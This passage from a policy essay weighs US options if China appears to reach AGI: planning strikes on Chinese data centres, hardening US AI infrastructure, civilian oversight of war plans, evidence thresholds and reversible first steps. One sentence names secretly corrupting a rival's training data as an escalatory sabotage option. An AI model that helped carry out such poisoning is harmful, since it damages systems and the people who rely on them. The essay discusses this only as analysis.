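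A plan's timing might also put pressure on the president, as the timing of the planned attack on Liège did on German leaders in 1914. A strike on Chinese data centres would also have to come early, because its chance of success would fall as engineers copied the model to more places. Its drafters could honestly tell the president that waiting for better evidence would ruin the plan.

If the plan leaked, China might hide copies of its models, move its computers underground or write a matching plan of its own. Supporters can answer that the idea is already public, and that Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026. Chinese officers have surely considered the possibility of such an attack, but an official document naming units and targets would still alarm them more than a research institute's report. Some preparations are provocative even without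 a leak, since Chinese engineers who found American software hidden in a data centre could not tell whether it was meant for spying or sabotage.

Refusing to plan also carries risks. Civilians have in the past told commands not to plan, for fear of leaks, and later found that they had no plan. Without a prepared plan for an AI crisis, the Pacific staff would probably adapt part of its Taiwan plan within days, and civilians would have little time to challenge the result. Someone who wants to prevent a strike might do better to take part in the planning than to forbid it.

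### Preparing to ride it out

Frelinger and Mueller draw a different lesson from the Cold War. Under their AGI Rideout strategy, the United States would make its AI industry harder to disrupt and develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons, so that neither side gained much by attacking. The strategy doesn't aim to win the race or slow it down. Missile submarines had a similar effect on the nuclear rivalry, because a country whose weapons could survive a first strike had less reason to strike first. Mueller also co-wrote the RAND criticism of MAIM, which is consistent with this strategy.

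Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, also puts resilience and risk management at the centre of AI strategy. Some of this work has begun. In the 2026 act, Congress told the National Security Agency's AI Security Center to write guidance on protecting advanced AI from theft and sabotage. Trump's June directive called for agencies to partner with AI companies by sharing warnings, helping to vet their staff and running mock attacks on their systems.

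A government can prepare in this way without knowing when a rival has reached AGI. A hospital that can run for a week without its network is better protected against a superhuman Chinese hacker, an ordinary criminal or a power cut. If the report of a breakthrough proves false, the government will have wasted some money without starting a war.

Supporters of intervention can object that resilience only delays the danger, since better defences may fail a year later if AI doubles the rival's speed of research. The objection is serious, but an attack that leaves copies behind also only delays the danger, and at far greater risk. A more practical difficulty is that no single department is responsible for all this work, and much of it must be finished before the crisis. American preparations to counter Chinese weapons might also look to Beijing like preparations to attack.

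### Safeguards for a prepared plan

A government that plans in advance can still try to keep the plan from narrowing the president's choice. Evidence from past crises gives reasonable support for making the first steps reversible, but very little for giving plans an expiry date.

Civilians can help write the plan from the start, as they did when they gave the Navy's plan for blockading Cuba a new purpose. But their involvement does not guarantee a better plan. Rumsfeld's deputies helped draft the plan for invading Iraq, which provided too few troops to keep order afterwards. Civilians are more likely to improve a plan if they come from several departments and are free to disagree with the Secretary of Defense.

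Planners could also work out the non-military options in as much detail as the attack. For an agreement with China, they would need a draft text, a method of counting chips and a list of trained inspectors. This work could build on the channel for AI talks that Trump and Xi agreed to set up in May 2026. The best historical support for preparing such options is indirect. In September 2001 Bush relied heavily on the CIA's plan, which was the most developed, but it was a plan for a covert war. Kennedy's secret deal over the missiles in Turkey is evidence against the need for such preparation, since he reached it without staff drafting it. No leader in these crises had a finished diplomatic plan to compare with a finished plan for a strike.

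The government could also write down how much evidence it needs before anyone offers the president an attack. Suppose officials think there is a 5 percent chance that China has reached AGI, and then a source reports that it has. The source would report this 90 percent of the time if it were true and 10 percent of the time if it were false. By Bayes' rule, the chance is now 0.045 / (0.045 + 0.095), or 32 percent. The same report from a second, independent source of equal quality would raise it to 81 percent. A rule requiring two independent sources could have stopped the report about the Chinese ship early, because all of it came from one analyst's chatbot.

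Such a rule fails if the sources share an error. In 2002 American intelligence agencies wrongly stated with high confidence that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons programmes. The government would also have to agree on what the evidence should prove. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, reports that in September Trump gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition of "super intelligence". A definition written for other purposes could end up in a war plan only because it is available. The Federation of American Scientists suggests watching for specific abilities instead, such as automating research or working for long periods without supervision. Whatever the threshold, it should allow officials to present an attack as an option without obliging the president to order one.

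Reversible first steps worked fairly well in the Cuban crisis, where Kennedy could let a tanker through the blockade without giving up the rest of it. Russia's partial mobilization in 1914 was also supposed to be a limited threat, but Germany warned that it would respond, and Russia ordered general mobilization the next day. The rival has to be able to see that a step is limited and can be undone. Freezing a company's assets meets this test, but secretly corrupting its training data does not, because its engineers cannot tell how far the damage goes or whether it has stopped.

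Expiry dates would force officials to review plans, which in this field would probably list the wrong companies and buildings after two years. But regular review does not ensure that leaders have alternatives. The German general staff renewed its deployment plans every year, and in the 1913 renewal it dropped the eastern plan, which the Kaiser seems not to have known. American nuclear planners also revised their plan regularly, yet for years it contained only massive attacks. A government could address the German problem by requiring the president's consent before any alternative to the main plan lapses, but there is no well-known case of a government trying this.
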